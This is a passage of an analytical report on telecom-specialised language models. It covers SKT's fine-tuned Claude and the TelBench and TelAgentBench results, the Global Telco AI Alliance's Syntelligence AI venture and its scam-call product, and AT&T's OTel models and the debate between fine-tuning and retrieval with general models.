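One task is to recognize the names of plans and products, which customers often shorten. For example, "Regular" in "Is Regular any good?" refers to a tariff called 5GX Regular. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.368 out of 1 on this task, compared with 0.860 on judging customer satisfaction. The gap makes sense because a general model's training text includes many satisfied and annoyed people but very few mentions of SKT's tariffs. Using a larger model didn't help, since the smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored highest on names, at 0.451. Fine-tuning could plausibly help, and so could giving the model a list of current tariffs.

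TelBench also has 800 questions about running and repairing SKT's network, which an LLM wrote from the company's infrastructure documents. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of a sample of general models on these questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.776 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.482. The model in Amazon's experiment also worked from technical documents, so these questions would have been a natural test for it and would have given Mann a real accuracy figure. But Lee and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models and left specialized telecom models to future work. TelAgentBench, a year later, didn't include any specialized telecom models either.

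TelAgentBench does compare reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with models that answer directly. In one question, the model has to work out the price of a phone plan after a contract discount. It must find the monthly price of 66,550 won in one document and the discount of 5,500 won in another, then subtract to get 61,050 won. On calculations like this across several documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on scored 0.913, and Claude Haiku 3.5, which has no reasoning mode, scored 0.174.

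Reasoning also helped when a customer left out a detail that the model should have asked for, such as the month of the bill she was asking about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 handled 37 percent of these cases correctly, and Haiku 3.5 handled none. Planning a trip with a suitable roaming package was even harder. Opus 4.1 did best, but only 28 percent of its plans met every requirement.

Reasoning models did not always score higher. Among models with freely available weights, those without reasoning did better at planning, because the reasoning models often broke the required format. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 kept less closely to the documents they were given than the company's older GPT-4o, scoring about 0.67 compared with 0.858. Lee and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5's poor result to answers that stopped early because the model had used up its allowance on reasoning. The reasoning models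 were also mostly newer than the others, and some were much larger, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

These results matter for the fine-tuned Claude because Claude 3 Sonnet had no reasoning mode. By late 2025, an operator could either fine-tune an older model or give a newer one a good prompt and the right documents. The newer model would probably do better on questions about bills and discounts, but the fine-tuned one might handle the operator's vocabulary better. Neither SKT nor Anthropic has published a comparison of the two approaches.

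The best outside evidence that fine-tuning can still be worthwhile comes from a version of Google's Gemma that the American operator AT&T fine-tuned. In the Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks 2.0 from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, it got the highest score on TeleLogs, a test of finding the causes of faults in 5G networks, although the leading general models were best overall. Fault-finding is a narrow task with checkable answers, which makes it a much easier target for fine-tuning than a model meant to serve customers, marketing and sales in several languages.

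## The shared model planned by the Global Telco AI Alliance

### From a letter of intent to a joint venture

In October 2023, two months after the Anthropic deal, SKT signed a letter of intent with Deutsche Telekom to develop a multilingual LLM for customer service. According to Fulde's *SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom develop LLM for telcos*, they planned to work with AI companies such as Anthropic, whose model was then Claude 2, and Meta, whose Llama 2 anyone could download. Claude was therefore one of several candidates from the start.

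Deutsche Telekom already had a use for the model in its German service chatbot, Ask Magenta. The chatbot could help with more than 380 kinds of request and held over four million conversations a year. It solved more than a third of customers' problems immediately, and human staff took over many of the others. The two companies would have had a simple way to judge a telecom LLM, because if it understood customers better, the share of problems solved immediately should have risen.

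In February 2024 the alliance, which by then included SoftBank of Japan, announced that its five members would set up a joint venture to build the model. They planned to establish the company that year. According to Fulde (2024), fine-tuning had already started on customer-service chats with the personal details disguised.

In May, SKT's head of management strategy, Choi Hwan-seok, told investors that SKT would supply a telecom LLM to the alliance's members. He expected this to strengthen its bargaining position with big technology companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT "Enhancing Negotiation Power with Big Tech through Global Telco LLM"*. The five operators signed the joint venture agreement in June.

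| Announcement | Languages named | AI developers named | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKT and Deutsche Telekom, October 2023 | German, English, Korean | Anthropic, Meta | First version due in the first quarter of 2024 |
| Five operators, February 2024 | Korean, English, German, Arabic, Japanese | None | Fine-tuning under way |
| Five operators, June 2024 | Korean, English, German, Arabic, Bahasa | None | Demonstrations of possible uses |

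Neither of the 2024 announcements mentions Anthropic, Claude or a finished first version. The operators may still have been using Claude, since SKT was building its own Telco LLM partly on it that spring. According to Deutsche Telekom, at the June signing they showed a fine-tuned LLM that suggested answers to call-centre agents and completed the work after a call. SKT later used Claude for the same tasks, so the demonstration may have been SKT's, but the operators didn't identify the model.

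The languages suggest that the alliance's Telco LLM was not simply the model Anthropic had described in August 2023. Anthropic had named Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish. None of the alliance's lists include Spanish, and only February's includes Japanese. By June the operators had added Bahasa (Indonesian or Malay), which would suit Singtel's customers in Indonesia. Japanese may have been dropped because SoftBank was developing its own Japanese LLMs, although the June list is explicitly incomplete.

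None of these announcements reports that any member other than SKT used the Claude-based model. Singtel's chief information officer, William Woo, came closest in June 2024, when he said that a customised telecom LLM "definitely outperforms" a general one on telecom tasks. His remark, quoted in The Mobile Network's *Syntelligence AI is the Global Telco AI Alliance now*, suggests that Singtel had tried such a model, but he did not name it or give any scores.

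### Syntelligence AI and its first product

In March 2025 Ryu, SKT's chief executive, still called the Telco LLM the joint venture's "core project". The Asia Business Daily's *SKT-led Telecom Alliance GTAA Accelerates LLM Development* (2025) reported that the five operators had established the venture, but the company, Syntelligence AI, did not start work until late 2025. Prateek Choudhary, who had worked on AI at Meta, became its chief executive that October. He told The Mobile Network that the process had taken longer than expected because so many companies were involved.

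The chair is SKT's Jeong Seok-geun, spelled Suk-Geun Chung in *Global telcos form London AI venture to fight spam calls* (Mitchell, 2026). Jeong argued in August 2023 that operators should negotiate as a group with big technology companies. Woo is also on the board.

Syntelligence started with $37.5 million and had nine employees in February 2026. Singtel took a 20 percent stake, according to TelecomTV's *Five major telcos pump $37.5m into AI venture* (2026). Since the five stakes are equal, each operator probably paid about $7.5 million. SKT had invested thirteen times that amount in Anthropic in August 2023. The venture's budget could pay for fine-tuning an existing model, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of training a leading LLM from scratch.

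Its first product is meant to protect people from fraudulent calls. Before the phone rings, software checks network data, such as where the call comes from and whether the same number has called 25 others in the past two hours. The customer can let an AI assistant take a suspicious call and find out what the caller wants. If she answers it herself and has agreed to monitoring, a model listens and warns her when, for example, the caller presses her for her card number. Choudhary told TelecomTV that phone makers and app developers can't do this as well because they lack the network data.

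Deutsche Telekom was integrating the product at OTE, its Greek subsidiary, by the industry's Barcelona congress in March 2026, according to TelcoTitans' *DT picks Greece as first stop for Syntelligence AI venture* (2026). Inside Telecom's *Syntelligence AI Utilizes Advanced Technology to Fight Global Telecom Scams* reported that the founding operators were also testing it. They have not promised to buy it and will compare it with rival products. Syntelligence's website also lists a voice assistant called Welcome Manager, which would greet and help customers. This is closer to the alliance's original idea, but the company has disclosed little about it.

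Choudhary said in February 2026 that Syntelligence had deferred work on telecom-specific LLMs. A month later he told TelecomTV that it still planned to build a multilingual one "at some point down the line", if it turned out to need one. He added that Syntelligence could draw on the Korean LLM that SKT was building, probably meaning A.X rather than the telecom version of Claude. By early December 2026 Syntelligence had apparently announced neither a telecom LLM nor a date for one.

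### Why Choudhary put the model off

Choudhary's main reason is that general models have improved so quickly. He told The Mobile Network that they were "not as good" when the alliance made its plans, but now they get better every week. Mark Austin, who runs data science at AT&T and is a prominent supporter of telecom-trained models, partly agrees. SiliconANGLE's *Telco-specific AI models rise as operators confront limits of frontier LLMs* (2026) reported his remark that until recently the leading models could not reliably explain how a radio access network, which connects phones to masts, interacts with the core network behind it. "Until recently" implies that they now can.

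Choudhary also argues that a good general model doesn't need training on an operator's documents, because RAG can supply them when a question comes in.

Finally, he expects telecom training to add little to the fraud product. This is plausible, because the signs of a scam in conversation, such as false urgency or a request for a PIN, have little to do with telecom. Choudhary's decision concerns only the language model, since Syntelligence trains other models on the operators' data to calculate from call patterns how likely a call is to be a scam.

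For this product the argument seems right to me in substance, but it doesn't extend very far.

 

Choudhary spoke mostly about pre-training, which means building a model on telecom data from an early stage. The alliance's plan, as Nemat of Deutsche Telekom described it in October 2023, was to adapt existing LLMs, which is much cheaper. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can be worth the money even if pre-training isn't.

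Choudhary says customer care may be an exception, because customers ask for very specific information about their operator. But he finds even this "a little bit questionable", since a general model can look the information up. His doubt is more convincing for facts than for tone, which was one of SKT and Amazon's reasons for fine-tuning Claude.

### The case for telecom-trained models

The GSMA took the opposite position in March 2026, when it launched Open Telco AI, a programme to develop open models, data and tests for the industry. It argued that leading general models still underperform on telecom tasks, and noted that only 16 percent of operators' generative AI deployments were in network operations (GSMA, 2026). That figure is weak evidence of underperformance, because operators may be cautious about systems whose mistakes could cut off service. SKT and SoftBank contribute to the programme,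 and Deutsche Telekom and e&'s UAE business take part. Most of the alliance's members therefore support telecom-trained models through the programme, although their own venture has postponed its own.

AT&T supplied the programme's first family of models, OTel. According to Markus (2026), in *Creating and Sharing Dedicated AI Models for the Telco Industry*, AT&T's chief data officer argued that existing leading LLMs "aren't built for telco". Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues (2026), in *OTel*, provide the best evidence for this view. They fine-tuned 17 open LLMs with 0.27 to 32 billion weights and compared each with its untuned version. Every model received relevant passages with each question, as in RAG, and two other LLMs judged whether its answers were correct.

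All 17 models improved with fine-tuning, by 3.3 to 9.4 percentage points. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights rose from 49.0 to 58.4 percent, and the best model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, rose from 84.5 to 87.8 percent. The Gemma model gained fewer points, but it started with fewer errors. Fine-tuning eliminated about 21 percent of its errors (3.3 / 15.5) and 18 percent of the Qwen model's (9.4 / 51.0).

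This directly challenges Choudhary's argument about documents, because models that already had the right kind of passages still benefited from training. However, the test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with how that collection phrases questions and answers.

Training improved document search even more. Tavakkoli and colleagues scored search models on how near the top they ranked the relevant passages. Training raised the score of the smallest model, which has 22 million weights, from 24.1 to 83.8 percent, almost matching the 83.9 percent of an untuned model more than 300 times its size. The larger model scored 93.1 percent after tuning. An operator that follows Choudhary's advice and relies on a general LLM could therefore still gain from training its search model on telecom text. SKT's customer centre already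 uses Claude with SKT's own retrieval model.

Tavakkoli and colleagues also compared a separate 8.3-billion-weight OTel model with leading general models on the GSMA's seven telecom tests. These models had to answer without any documents.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Causes of 5G faults | Open radio network specifications | Technical tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTel, 8.3 billion weights | 86.0 | 96.3 | 94.1 | 61.8 |
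| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 37.0 |

OTel's lead over Claude ranged from 4 points on open radio specifications to 26 on the causes of faults. The average is impressive for such a small model, but its training included many telecom questions and answers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

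The comparison also leaves out the option Choudhary prefers, a general model that is given documents to read. Tavakkoli and colleagues did provide documents in one test, but there they compared tuned open models only with the untuned versions. An operator choosing between a telecom-trained model and a leading general one would want to see both answer the same questions from the same documents.

In July 2026 AT&T released OTel 2.0, made by training a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). The model scored 91.74 percent on the GSMA's leaderboard, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*. Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* pointed out that the top three models were all trained for telecom. In the GSMA's earlier Benchmarks 2.0, leading general models had performed best overall. In November the GSMA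 and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, signed a letter of intent to support open telecom AI, but *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) reported that the letter was non-binding and had no funding or timeline yet.

AT&T's other argument is cost. It processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day, and software that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model has cut its AI costs by up to 90 percent, according to Markus (2026) in *The Tokenomics Equation*. A small telecom model would be another cheap option for that software. But the savings come mainly from using smaller or open models, which don't always need telecom training. Austin told Fierce Network that many older uses could probably move to open models with little more than a change of prompt (*Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*). He also said that AT&T built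 OTel partly to gain experience in training models, which an operator buying a finished model would not get.

### Network engineering and customer service

The evidence for OTel comes from network engineering. Tavakkoli and colleagues used technical standards, industry white papers and academic papers, all in English. Much of this material is public and applies to every operator. A question about how a phone switches between masts under the 5G standard has the same answer in Seoul and Bonn, so operators can share one model and the cost of training it.

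A shared model is harder to justify for customer service than for engineering, even if fine-tuning works well for a single operator, because each operator has its own tariffs and rules. A shared model could learn what operators have in common, such as the usual steps for moving a number or resetting a router, but a general model's training may already cover much of this.

Most of the public evidence on customer service comes from SKT, so it covers one operator and one language. Singtel could add to it by publishing whatever comparison Woo's statement was based on. But that comparison would have used a general model from June 2024 or earlier, before most of the improvement that Choudhary gives as his reason for waiting.
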